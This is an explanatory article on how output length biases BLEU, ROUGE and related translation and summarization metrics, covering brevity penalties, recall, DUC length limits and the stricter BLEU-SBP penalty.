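# Length effects in summarization and translation metrics before LLM judges

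## What do BLEU and ROUGE count, and where does length enter?

BLEU (2002) scores machine translations, and ROUGE (2004) scores automatic summaries. Both compare a system's output with references, which are human translations or summaries of the same source texts. They count the words and short word sequences that the output shares with the references, then convert the counts into a score between 0 and 1, which papers often multiply by 100.

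Both metrics remain in wide use. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analyzed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found BLEU in 81.5% of those on machine translation. Length affects both scores because BLEU divides the number of matches by the length of the system's output, and ROUGE, as researchers first used it, divides the number of matches by the length of the reference. Many of the length effects described below come from this difference.

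### Why scoring became automatic

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, wrote that judging translations by hand could take weeks or months, which was too slow for developers who changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped. They proposed to measure how close a machine translation is to professional human translations. People have to write these reference translations only once, and each new test then takes almost no further work.

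Summarization had the same difficulty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a yearly evaluation called the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). Assessors went through a human summary unit by unit and marked how much of each unit's content a system's summary covered. In *ROUGE*, Lin (2004) estimated that even a simple evaluation of this kind would take over 3,000 hours of labor. Lin argued in another 2004 paper, *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, that the need for so much labor was holding the field back.

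### N-grams, precision and recall

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The sentence "police killed the gunman" contains four 1-grams (unigrams), three 2-grams (bigrams) and one 4-gram, the whole sentence. Unigrams that the output shares with the reference are a sign that it has the right words, and longer shared n-grams are a sign that it has them in the right order.

Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. With a single reference, the number of matches is the same in both, and only the divisor differs.

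Either number is easy to inflate. Turian, Shen and Melamed (2003), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation*, noted that an output consisting only of "the" has a precision of 1, and that an output containing every word in the vocabulary has a recall of 1. Researchers therefore often combine the two in their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a text needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

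### What each formula counts

BLEU combines four precisions, for n-grams of one to four words, each computed over the whole test set rather than sentence by sentence. It also limits credit for repetition by counting a word as a match no more often than it occurs in any single reference. In an example from Papineni's group, the output is "the" repeated seven times, and a reference is "The cat is on the mat". Simple precision would be 7/7, but BLEU's is 2/7 because "the" occurs only twice in the reference.

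Precision lowers the score of an output that is too long, since every superfluous word increases the divisor, but it doesn't penalize an output that is too short. Papineni and colleagues showed this with the two-word output "of the", which has a unigram precision of 2/2 and a bigram precision of 1/1 against three references of 16 to 18 words. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, a factor that lowers the score of output shorter than the references.

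ROUGE is a family of measures. ROUGE-N, in its original definition, is n-gram recall:

ROUGE-N = n-grams that the summary shares with the reference / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Lin compared two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", with the reference "police killed the gunman". Each shares exactly one bigram with the reference, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score although they describe opposite events. ROUGE-L is 3/4 for the first and 2/4 for the second. The package also contains three variants that are now rare in papers. ROUGE-W gives extra credit for consecutive matches, ROUGE-S counts pairs of words in the right order with any gap between them,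 and ROUGE-SU adds single words to those pairs.

The emphasis on recall came from DUC. Lin and Hovy (2003), in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, first ran IBM's BLEU program unchanged on summaries from DUC 2001. On the single-document task, with one reference each, its ranking of the systems correlated at 0.66 with the human ranking. They then switched to recall because the DUC assessors had in effect been judging how much of the human summary each system covered. Recall by itself did not improve the agreement. The correlation was still only about 0.6 with n-grams of one to four words, but it rose to 0.99 when they counted single words and left out very common ones such as "the". The summaries in that task all had a target of 100 words. Precision and recall put equally long outputs in much the same order, and the choice between them begins to matter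 when lengths vary.

Lin and Hovy also saw that length should be scored differently in summaries than in translations. If two summaries contain equivalent content, the shorter one is better, so they suggested replacing BLEU's brevity penalty with a "brevity bonus". In their experiments they set the bonus to 1, so it had no effect.

Today "ROUGE-1" may mean precision, recall or F1, and papers do not always specify which. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE and found that F1 over the full length of the summary had become standard, although many authors still describe the metric as recall-oriented. Only 5% of the papers listed their settings. Grusky also took the first three sentences of each article in CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news stories with human-written highlights, and scored them as a summary using both recall and F1. ROUGE-1 recall was 10.88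 points higher than ROUGE-1 F1 on a 100-point scale, while the average gap between the five leading systems on the same data was 0.50 points. Length explains why recall was the higher score, because recall exceeds F1 when the output is longer than the reference.

### A short summary and a long one

Suppose the reference has 50 words. Summary A has 40 words, and 20 of them match words in the reference. Summary B adds 40 words to Summary A, and 8 of the added words match.

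| | Words | Matching words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 40 | 20 | 20/50 = 0.40 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 0.444 |
| Summary B | 80 | 28 | 28/50 = 0.56 | 28/80 = 0.35 | 0.431 |

The longer summary, B, has much higher recall than A but much lower precision, though the precision gap is slightly smaller. A has a slightly higher F1, but if B's extra 40 words had brought 9 matches instead of 8, B's F1 would have been 0.446, higher than A's.

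Adding words to a summary can't lower its unigram recall, because the divisor stays at 50 and each new word either adds a match or leaves the count unchanged. The same is true for bigrams and longer n-grams if the new words go at the end, but a word added in the middle can break up a sequence that used to match. A system can raise its precision by keeping only the words most likely to match. If Summary A were cut to five words that all match the reference, its precision would be 1.0 and its recall 0.10.

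A system can raise its recall by writing more, or its precision by writing less, without getting any better at choosing what to include. BLEU applies a brevity penalty to very short output. The ROUGE-N formula has no equivalent penalty for very long output, and the DUC organizers dealt with that by setting the length of the summaries in advance.

### Length effect and length bias

B's higher recall may be justified. The eight extra matches might belong to a fact that A leaves out, such as the number of people hurt in an accident, and a reader who wanted to know what happened would then have good reason to prefer B. But recall would also be 0.56 if the eight matches were words like "the", "of" and "said", picked up by chance in 40 words of padding.

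A length effect is any change in a score that goes with output length, whether or not quality changes too. A length bias is a length effect that remains when true quality is held constant. If B is the better summary, its higher score is a length effect but may involve no length bias.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compared summarization systems on CNN/Daily Mail and found two with very similar ROUGE-1 F1 scores, even though one wrote summaries about 40% longer than the other's. Some users will prefer the more informative summary and others the shorter one, and a single score cannot reflect both preferences. The paper recommends treating length as a separate aspect of summary quality.

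Measuring how much of a length effect is bias requires holding quality constant while length varies, which is hard to do with real summaries. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) first grouped summaries by the length of the source article and of the reference, so that neither could distort the comparison. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how the score changes as summaries get longer. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.72 points for each ten-percentile increase in summary length. Next they shuffled the summaries and scored each one against the reference for a different article. A summary of the wrong article is worthless at any length, so any remaining trend must come from the counting. ROUGE-1 still rose by 0.46 points per ten percentiles.

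Most of the slope survived for single words, but for ROUGE-2 the rise fell from 0.39 points to 0.03, presumably because two unrelated texts often share a word but seldom share two in a row. The 0.46 also only approximates the bias among real summaries, because a summary of the right article may already have matched most of the common words in its reference, leaving fewer for padding to match.

### Measuring systems and training them

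Reward models and LLM judges, two newer kinds of scoring, also have trouble telling quality from length. Developers train a reward model on people's preference judgments so that it can score outputs, and those scores can then be used to train another model. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The prompt can be simple. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the judge an article and two summaries and asked it to name the better one. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers that Yang and colleagues analyzed from before 2023, and in 46% of those from 2025.

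Fang and colleagues noted that a longer text can score higher on BLEU and ROUGE by repeating segments of the reference, and that earlier studies had found LLM judges can favor longer answers. To control for length, they kept only articles whose human summary had between 95 and 105 words, and asked the models to write about 100. This left roughly one article in seven from their two datasets, and the findings apply only to summaries of about 100 words.

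The effect of a length bias also depends on how people use the score. When researchers only measure finished systems, the bias can rank them in the wrong order. If developers use the score to train a system or to choose among its outputs, the bias also affects the texts themselves, and training a system to raise its recall, for example, encourages longer outputs.

Using the same metric to select translations and to evaluate them makes its scores hard to trust. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. In one experiment, they had a translation model produce 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence and used COMET, a neural-network metric, to help select one. Compared with the model's ordinary output, the average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. This disagreement alone does not show which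 metric was wrong, but in a similar comparison with human ratings, COMET scores were too high for the translations that COMET had helped select.

A common precaution is to select translations with one metric and report results with others. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with a quality estimation metric, which scores them against the source text without a reference. It then evaluates them with five other metrics, including BLEU, and has human raters check the English–Japanese output. The precaution works less well when the metrics are closely related. Pombal and colleagues found that selecting translations with BLEURT, a neural metric like COMET, also distorted the COMET scores, though less than selecting with COMET itself.

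## How does BLEU's brevity penalty work, and how could systems get around it?

BLEU multiplies an average of the output's n-gram precisions by the brevity penalty. Papineni and colleagues saw no need to penalize long output separately, because the precision term already lowers its score.

Both numbers describe the test set as a whole, so a system has to produce about the right number of words in total but can use more of them in some sentences and fewer in others. By 2008 researchers had found that this freedom could raise a system's score while its translations got worse.

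### Clipping, and the case against recall

Clipping is BLEU's limit on the credit for repeated words. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) justified clipping by pointing out that a system could otherwise repeat a phrase from the reference until its output was as long as expected.

In practice, clipping makes little difference. In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) removed or replaced the parts of BLEU one at a time and compared each variant with human rankings of 10,278 sentence pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. BLEU's tau was 0.2116 with clipping and 0.2102 without it.

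Clipping doesn't penalize the two-word output "of the", which has perfect precision. The traditional remedy is to add recall, but BLEU's designers wanted to use several references per sentence, and these often express the same idea in different words. In their example, the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The output "I always invariably perpetually do" contains all five distinct words in the references, while the correct translation "I always do" contains only three, so recall over all the references would favor the worse translation. Papineni's group considered matching synonyms across the references and computing recall on concepts, but thought this too complicated because references also differ in length, word order and syntax. They used length instead, and *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* describes the result as a "recall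 on length".

The objection to recall loses its force when there is only one reference. That is the usual case, according to Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*. With single references, Song and colleagues could test directly whether the penalty does the work of recall:

| Variant of BLEU | With brevity penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram precision | 0.2116 | 0.1879 |
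| n-gram recall | 0.1942 | 0.2387 |

Song's group found that, for single sentences, the brevity penalty improved agreement with human rankings when the metric used precision and worsened it when the metric used recall, which already lowers the score of short output. At this level, the recall variant without a penalty also did better than BLEU. When the group ranked whole systems, the variants performed too similarly to tell apart.

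### The formula

Let *c* be the number of words in the system's output for the whole test set. Let *r* be the effective reference length. To find it, the program takes, for each sentence, the length of the reference closest in length to the output, and adds these lengths up. The brevity penalty is then:

BP = 1, if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c), if c ≤ r

The full score is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

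Here p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions for n-grams of one to four words. The fourth root of their product is their geometric mean. Papineni's group preferred it to an ordinary average, which p₁ would dominate because precision falls roughly exponentially as n-grams get longer.

If the output is as long as the references, the exponent is 0 and the penalty is 1. At 90% of the reference length the penalty is about 0.895, and at half the length it is about 0.368. For the two-word output "of the", the closest reference has 16 words, so the penalty is e^(1 − 16/2) = e^−7, or about 0.0009.

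Papineni's group computed the penalty over the whole test set because averaging sentence penalties would punish small deviations in short sentences harshly. Scored separately, a 4-word output for a 5-word reference would have its score multiplied by 0.78, and a 24-word output for a 25-word reference by 0.96, although each is one word short. BLEU adds up the lengths first, so one extra word in another sentence makes up for either shortfall.

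Most researchers still compute BLEU this way. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) reviewed 345 machine translation papers from two major conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, and only one paper stated that it averaged sentence scores.

### What the penalty rewards

The formula also determines how the score changes when a system adds words that match nothing. The figures that follow are calculated from the formula, not taken from experiments.

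If the number of matches stays fixed as the output gets longer, BLEU rises until the output length *c* is about equal to the reference length *r*, then falls. Each of the four precisions has a fixed numerator and a divisor close to *c*, so their geometric mean varies roughly as 1/c, and BLEU varies roughly as BP/c. Below the reference length, the logarithm of BP/c is 1 − r/c − log c, and its slope, (r − c)/c², is positive. Above it, BP stays at 1 and the score falls roughly as 1/c.

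| Output length / reference length | Brevity penalty | BLEU with matches fixed, relative to full length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.368 | 0.736 |
| 80% | 0.779 | 0.973 |
| 90% | 0.895 | 0.994 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 110% | 1 | 0.909 |
| 150% | 1 | 0.667 |

A system whose output is half as long as the references can therefore raise its score by about 36% (a factor of e/2) by padding the output to full length with words that match nothing. This gain is a length bias as defined earlier, because the score rises although the translation has not improved.

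The approximation ignores that a sentence of 10 words has only 9 bigrams, 8 trigrams and 7 four-word sequences. Padding therefore increases the number of longer n-grams by a larger proportion than the number of words. The gain is 24% rather than 36% if every sentence grows from 10 to 20 words, and 30% if every sentence grows from 20 to 40. The padding also must not break up sequences that used to match, which putting it at the end avoids.

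Even with clipping, a system can reduce the brevity penalty by repeating a phrase to lengthen its output. The repeats add no matches, but they still count toward the output length *c*.

Padding still scores lower than translating the rest of the sentence. If a half-length output has average precision *p*, it scores 0.368*p*, and padding it to full length raises the score to about 0.5*p*. Filling the second half with words that match as often as those in the first half raises it to *p*. The gain from padding also shrinks as the output approaches full length, to less than 1% for output that starts at 90% of the reference length.

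Any added word raises the score while the output is shorter than the reference, but past that length an added word helps only if it is more likely to match than the words already there. This gives systems a strong incentive to aim for the references' total length and to fill any shortfall with the words most likely to match.

### Which reference sets the length?

When a sentence has several references, the brevity penalty depends on which one supplies the reference length. Papineni's group chose the closest in length, so that an output as long as any one of the references (12, 15 or 17 words in their example) would escape the penalty. NIST, the US standards institute, adapted IBM's program for its own evaluations and for years used the shortest reference when it computed BLEU. A third option is to use the average length.

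Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008), in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, pointed out that each convention has a drawback. Applying the formula to a single sentence with references of 12, 15 and 17 words shows what they are:

| Output length | Closest reference | Shortest reference | Average reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.627 |
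| 12 words | 1 | 1 | 0.801 |
| 13 words | 1 | 1 | 0.880 |
| 14 words | 0.931 | 1 | 0.953 |
| 15 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the penalty uses the closest reference length, a 14-word output is penalized because the nearest reference has 15 words, but a 13-word output is not, because the nearest reference has 12. A system can therefore escape the penalty by deleting a word. If the penalty uses the average reference length, an output identical to the 12-word reference has its score multiplied by 0.801. Using the shortest reference length avoids both problems, but it is the most lenient toward short output and becomes more lenient as references are added, since each new one may be shorter than the rest.

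The choice of reference-length convention can noticeably change the score. In *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) deleted 10% of the words from one of four human references and scored the remainder as if it were a system's output. Under the shortest-reference convention, it still scored 1. Its precision was perfect because all or nearly all of the remaining word sequences came from a reference, and its total length was still enough to avoid the penalty. Under the closest-reference convention, it scored 0.90.

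NIST later switched its default from the shortest reference to the one closest in length, using the shorter one if two are equally close. The version history in *mteval-v13a.pl*, a copy of its scoring script, dates the change to version 13. A BLEU score from an older paper with several references may therefore have been calculated with a more lenient penalty than a newer one. As Post noted, the choice makes no difference when there is only one reference.

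NIST also designed a metric of its own, with a different penalty. NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001), a set of slides, describes this penalty as "gentler" than BLEU's. At first NIST's tool penalized output that was too long as well, but the script's history shows that NIST dropped this part after a meeting in January 2002. The final version appears in Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*:

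NIST penalty = exp(−β × (log(c/r))²), if c < r

Here *r* is the average reference length, and β is about 4.2, which makes the penalty 0.5 when the output is two thirds as long as the references. Doddington wanted small variations in length to affect the score less, while still discouraging systems from gaming it. At 90% of the reference length, the NIST penalty is 0.954 and BLEU's is 0.895. Below about 76%, the NIST penalty is harsher than BLEU's, and at half the reference length it is 0.13 compared with BLEU's 0.37.

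With this milder slope, the same arithmetic puts the highest NIST score at about 89% of the reference length instead of 100%, if the matches stay fixed. A system with full-length output could then raise its score by about 6% by deleting unmatched words until it reached that length. NIST also limits the benefit of padding with common words by giving more weight to matching n-grams that are rarer in the references, so a chance match on "the" adds little.

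### Moving words from one sentence to another

Under all of these conventions, the penalty depends on total length. Suppose a test set has two sentences, each with a 20-word reference. A system that writes 30 words for one and 10 for the other matches the total reference length of 40 words, so its penalty is 1 and its score isn't reduced. Chiang and colleagues called this a serious weakness. They described three cases in which it had distorted comparisons between versions of the same system, which BLEU was designed to make.

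One case involved the sign test, which checks whether the difference between two systems is statistically significant. The test requires a judgment of which system translated each sentence better, but BLEU is a score for a whole test set. Researchers therefore approximated this judgment by taking a baseline system's complete output, replacing one sentence with the other system's translation, and recording whether BLEU for the whole set rose or fell. They then restored the original sentence and moved on to the next one.

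Chiang's group applied the test to two versions of a system. The longer version had a BLEU score of 29.6 and a length ratio of 1.02, and the shorter had a score of 29.3 and a length ratio of 0.97. Whichever version was the baseline, the test found the other significantly better.

This happens because the penalty depends on total length. The longer version was long enough that replacing any one sentence with a shorter translation could raise precision without triggering the penalty, though replacing all of them would have triggered it. The shorter version was already penalized, and each longer sentence substituted into it slightly reduced the penalty.

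Zhao and colleagues found the same contradiction in a Chinese evaluation campaign, between two systems that scored 0.2611 and 0.2532. Switching from the shortest reference to the closest one lowered the second score to 0.2437, but each system still tested as significantly better than the other.

The second case concerned test sets with more than one kind of text. Chiang's group built three Arabic–English systems and tuned them for BLEU, one on newswire, one on weblogs and one on a mixture. They then translated a mixed test set twice, once with the specialized system that suited each document and once with the mixed system for everything.

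| Test documents | Mixed system: BLEU | Length ratio | Specialized systems: BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
| All | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

The mixed system scored lower on newswire and weblogs separately, but 1.1 BLEU points higher on the two combined. Its newswire translations were 14% too long and its weblog translations 13% too short, so in the combined set the extra words in the newswire translations made up for most of the missing words in the weblog translations.

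The penalty accounts for only part of the gap. The specialized systems had almost the same overall length ratio as the mixed system, so the two penalties were about 0.97 and 0.96, which changes the score by roughly a third of a point. The rest must come from precision, which also depends on how a system distributes its words across the test set. Cavalin and colleagues show with a simplified version of BLEU that precision over a whole test set is an average of the sentences' precisions, weighted by output length. The mixed system gave its better translations more weight because it wrote more words for newswire, where its translations matched the references well, and fewer for weblogs, where they matched badly.

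A system can benefit from this without being designed to. The weblog references in one of the group's datasets had 1.52 English words per Arabic word, compared with 1.3 to 1.37 for newswire. A system that uses one intermediate ratio for both will produce too many words for newswire and too few for weblogs.

In the third case, Chiang's group allowed a Chinese–English system to delete source words instead of translating them. It deleted about 8% of them, and BLEU on the test set rose significantly, from 39.3 to 40.1. Some of that gain may have been deserved, because certain Chinese function words have no English counterpart and leaving out a word can make the rest of the translation more fluent. The number of matching n-grams also rose, so precision did not increase only because the output contained fewer n-grams.

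To separate these benefits from the weakness in BLEU, the group built a version that could only delete whole sentences. It translated each sentence independently and could not move information from a deleted sentence into another, so readers lost whatever it deleted. The system deleted 10.2% of the words in the development set and 8.6% in the test set. BLEU did not drop significantly on either set, staying at 37.7 on the development set and going from 39.3 to 39.1 on the test set.

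Under the approximation from the padding example, deleting a tenth of the output raises BLEU if the deleted sentences held less than a tenth of the matches and the remaining output is long enough to keep the penalty at 1. A system that drops its worst-translated sentences easily meets the first condition. If the remaining output is too short, the penalty cancels some or all of the gain.

METEOR and MaxSim, two other metrics of the time, gave lower scores to both kinds of deletion, but GTM, an F-measure, rose from 41.0 to 41.9 with word deletion and to 41.3 with sentence deletion. The group had tuned all of these systems on BLEU and did not test the differences on the other metrics for significance.

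### A stricter penalty

Chiang's group proposed to clip lengths in the way that BLEU already clips matches. Before adding up the output lengths, the program caps each sentence at the length of its reference:

strict length ratio = sum of min(output length, reference length) / sum of reference lengths

The penalty is then exp(1 − 1/ratio), as before. In the example with two 20-word references and outputs of 30 and 10 words, the 30-word output counts as 20 words, so the ratio is 30/40. The penalty is 0.72 instead of 1 because the ten extra words in the long output no longer make up for the ten missing from the short one.

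The change resolved all three cases. The two versions that had each beaten the other now scored 28.0 and 27.8, and neither was significantly better. After the group tuned its Arabic systems on the new metric, the specialized systems were slightly ahead on newswire, weblogs and the combined set. Under the strict penalty, the system that deleted whole sentences lost 2.4 points on the test set. When the group tuned it on the strict metric, it almost entirely stopped deleting sentences. The benefit of deleting single words shrank to 0.2 points, which was not significant.

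The new metric, BLEU-SBP, also agreed better with human judgments than BLEU did. The comparison used data from a 2007 workshop in which people had judged translations into English on four criteria, including how fluent the translations were and how much of the meaning they preserved. The average rank correlation with these judgments was 71.9 for BLEU-SBP and 67.1 for BLEU, where 100 is perfect agreement.

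Chiang's group warned against relying on these figures. They had also designed a metric with adjustable penalties for inserted and deleted words. Its correlation rose to 78.9 when they set it to reward every inserted word, even irrelevant ones, although such a metric would score endless output highest. They suspected the workshop had too few systems for a reliable comparison and suggested adding deliberately very short and very long translations to such datasets. A better argument for the strict penalty is that it removed specific contradictions, which Zhao's group confirmed on different data.

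The strict penalty takes away some of the room Papineni's group had wanted to leave for ordinary variation between sentences. Outputs of 22 and 18 words for two 20-word references now get a penalty of 0.95, even if both are good translations. The strict penalty also doesn't stop a system from padding within a sentence. A 10-word output for a 20-word reference still gains from ten meaningless words, because the cap applies only above 20.

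The Chinese evaluation campaign that Zhao's group helped to run adopted BLEU-SBP, which has a stricter brevity penalty, alongside BLEU. In the Chinese–English news task, the system with the highest BLEU score produced 21,524 words, while the four reference translations had between 25,222 and 27,731. One of the system's sentences read "Zhang Xiuhua, after computer processing, and other personnel have been only two people". The source sentence was about a portrait in Zhang's home that had been edited on a computer to show only two men shaking hands.

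The strict penalty lowered this system's score from 0.281 to 0.263, the largest drop in the task. But a rule-based system's score also fell, from 0.228 to 0.219, so it remained well behind. When people rated 20 sentences from each system for how much of the meaning they preserved, on a scale from 1 to 5, the rule-based system got 3.7 and the BLEU winner 3.0. Twenty sentences is a small sample, and n-gram metrics may have underrated rule-based systems for reasons unrelated to length. Still, the example is consistent with the formula, because a length penalty can lower a system's score for missing words but doesn't depend on which words are missing.

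BLEU-SBP did not replace the original BLEU. Cavalin and colleagues found Post's program SacreBLEU in 183 of the 345 papers they examined. SacreBLEU reproduces the scores of the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The script behind those scores, *mteval-v13a.pl*, lets users choose between the closest and the shortest reference but has no option to cap the length of each sentence.

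## Why did ROUGE recall favor longer summaries, and how did fixed length limits contain this?

Adding words at the end of a summary never lowers its ROUGE recall, so a system without a length limit would do best to return everything. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) points out that in a similar task, if only recall counted, a system could get a perfect score on every question by returning the whole document collection.

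In DUC, where ROUGE had its first large-scale use, NIST specified how long every system's summaries should be. It set target lengths in 2001, added points for brevity in 2002, and from 2004 cut every summary off at a fixed limit.

### Why the assessors measured coverage

A translator has to convey the whole source sentence and add nothing, so a word that matches no reference may well be a mistake. People who summarize have to leave out most of the source, and they disagree about what to keep. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2002), Lin and Hovy analyzed the DUC 2001 results and found that human summaries scored only about 40% when assessors compared them with another person's summary of the same article, and about 29% when the summaries covered a set of articles. A fact that is missing from the reference may therefore still have been reasonable to include.

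*Introduction to DUC-2002* (Over and Liggett, 2002) describes how DUC's assessors compared each system's summary with a reference. NIST divided each reference into short units, roughly one clause each. For each unit, the assessor marked every sentence in the system's summary that expressed any of the same facts. The assessor then judged how much of the unit's meaning the marked sentences expressed together, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. The average over all units is the summary's coverage. If a reference has ten units and a summary conveys all of two, 60% of a third and none of the rest, its coverage is 26%.

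Coverage is a form of recall that counts meaning instead of words, and adding a sentence can't lower it. When the assessors reviewed the sentences they had left unmarked, they rarely found one unrelated to the subject of the reference. A precision score would still have penalized systems for the unmarked sentences.

The assessors' judgments were not very consistent. Lin and Hovy found that in 18% of the judgments for the DUC 2001 single-document task, the same text received more than one score against the same reference unit. Scores were also low. In 2002, 62% of the reference units had no coverage in the summaries that assessors compared with them, and about 42% had none even when people had written the summaries.

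Lin built the same emphasis into ROUGE. ROUGE-L, the variant based on the longest common subsequence, uses a weighted version of F1:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

The parameter β sets how much more recall counts than precision. With β = 1, the formula gives F1. For DUC, Lin set β so high that precision had no effect.

Lin and Hovy tested word recall on the multi-document summaries from DUC 2001, separately for each target length. With very common words excluded, the rank correlations with human scores were 0.88 for 50-word summaries, 0.90 for 100 words, and 0.98 for both 200 and 400 words. Recall could therefore rank systems much as the assessors did, at least when all the systems had the same target length.

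Even then, counting longer n-grams can favor longer wording. In an example from the same paper, the reference contains "United States of America". One summary uses the full name and another writes "United States". The full name matches more n-grams, although the shorter name is usually better in a summary.

### Target lengths and points for brevity

DUC 2001 asked for 100-word summaries of single articles and 50-, 100-, 200- and 400-word summaries of sets of articles. People wrote references at each length. According to *DUC in context*, a retrospective on the conference's first six years, the organizers expected length to matter a great deal, both to users and to system performance. Scores generally fell as the target got shorter, but the ranking of the systems changed little.

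The early length targets left some room for overruns. In 2002, NIST's own baseline programs, which mostly copied the opening sentences of articles, did not cut sentences short, and some of their summaries ran up to 15 words over the target. Under a recall measure, the extra words could raise a summary's score but not lower it.

In 2002 NIST also reported a second version of coverage that took length into account:

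length-adjusted coverage = 2/3 × coverage + 1/3 × brevity

brevity = (target length − actual length) / target length, if the summary is shorter than the target

Brevity is 0 for a summary that reaches or exceeds the target. The following examples, calculated from the formula, assume a target of 100 words:

| Summary length | Coverage | Brevity | Length-adjusted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.40 | 0 | 0.267 |
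| 60 words | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.333 |
| 140 words | 0.48 | 0 | 0.320 |
| 0 words | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |

The 60-word summary scores higher than the 100-word one because it conveys three quarters as much in 60% of the space. The 140-word summary also scores higher than the 100-word one because its extra coverage counts, while the formula adds no penalty for the 40 words over the target, since both summaries have a brevity of 0.

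The last row shows that the bonus was large for the systems of the time. Cutting a tenth of the target length adds 0.033 to the score, so the score rises overall if coverage falls by less than 5 percentage points. A full-length summary with 40% coverage, evenly spread, loses only 4 points of coverage with each tenth cut. If the formula is taken literally, its score keeps rising until nothing is left. The same is true of any such summary with coverage below 50%, and few systems came close to 50%.

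Over and Liggett concluded that the adjustment rewarded shorter summaries relative to longer ones, as intended. They singled out two systems that benefited, one of which was a headline generator from the research company BBN. They also noted that the right size for the bonus depends on the application. Brevity is more useful to someone scanning headlines than to someone who wants a full account.

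In 2003 NIST revised the measure so that it also penalized summaries over the target. Radev, Otterbacher and colleagues (2003), in *MEAD ReDUCs*, reprinted the official results for a task with 100-word summaries of news events. Three of the 16 systems had the same average coverage, 0.22, but wrote different numbers of sentences:

| System | Sentences per summary | Coverage | Length-adjusted coverage | Rank after adjustment |
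|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.178 | 3rd |
| 18 | 3.9 | 0.22 | 0.152 | 7th |
| 26 | 5.1 | 0.22 | 0.143 | 11th |

The systems are in the order the measure should produce, although the number of sentences is only a rough guide to length. Without the adjustment, the three systems would have tied for seventh place. The weight chosen for brevity moved one of them up four places and another down four, and NIST considered that weight dependent on the application.

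### Cutting every summary off at the limit

In 2004, NIST assumed an application with a fixed amount of space or time for each summary, where anything beyond the limit could not be used and a shorter summary would waste room. It therefore truncated summaries that were too long and dropped the brevity bonus. The limits were 75 bytes for very short summaries and 665 bytes for short ones, counting letters, digits, spaces and punctuation marks. *An Introduction to DUC-2004* (Over and Yen, 2004) reports that NIST had ROUGE cut the references at the same point as the systems' summaries.

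Truncation makes recall a fair way to compare systems because every system has the same word limit. If all outputs have *L* words and the reference has *R*, a summary with *m* matching words has recall *m/R* and precision *m/L*. Since *L* and *R* are the same for every system, only *m* can differ, so recall, precision and F1 all rank the systems in the same order.

In the earlier example with a 50-word reference, Summary B added 40 words to the 40 in Summary A. Eight of the added words matched the reference, which raised recall from 0.40 to 0.56. If both summaries are cut at 40 words and B's additions come at the end, each has a recall of 0.40. B can then improve only by replacing some of its first 40 words with better ones. Under this limit, filler takes up space that more useful words could have filled.

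A summary shorter than the limit can still gain from padding, but only until it reaches the limit. With a limit of 50 words, A keeps its 40 words and B has 50. If B's ten extra words match as often as the rest of its additions, they add two matches and raise its recall to 0.44. Under NIST's assumption, B deserves this gain if the extra words are informative, since the reader has room for them.

Truncation also makes the order of a summary matter, because a system that leaves a key fact to the end may lose it. One summary in Over and Yen's slides ends with "United Nations disarmamen", apparently because it reached the 665-byte limit.

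NIST kept the approach when it changed the task. *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* (2005) set a limit of 250 words, again truncating longer summaries and giving no bonus for shorter ones. *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* (2007) repeated these rules.

ROUGE agreed fairly well with human judgments under these conditions. Over and Yen compared systems' average ROUGE scores with their average coverage in two of the 2004 tasks, both with a limit of 665 bytes. ROUGE-1 correlated with coverage at 0.84 when the summaries were about news events, and at 0.95 when they answered questions such as "Who is Stephen Hawking?". This is good evidence that counting words can stand in for judging coverage, but it doesn't show whether recall was the right thing to measure, because the assessors were measuring a form of recall too.

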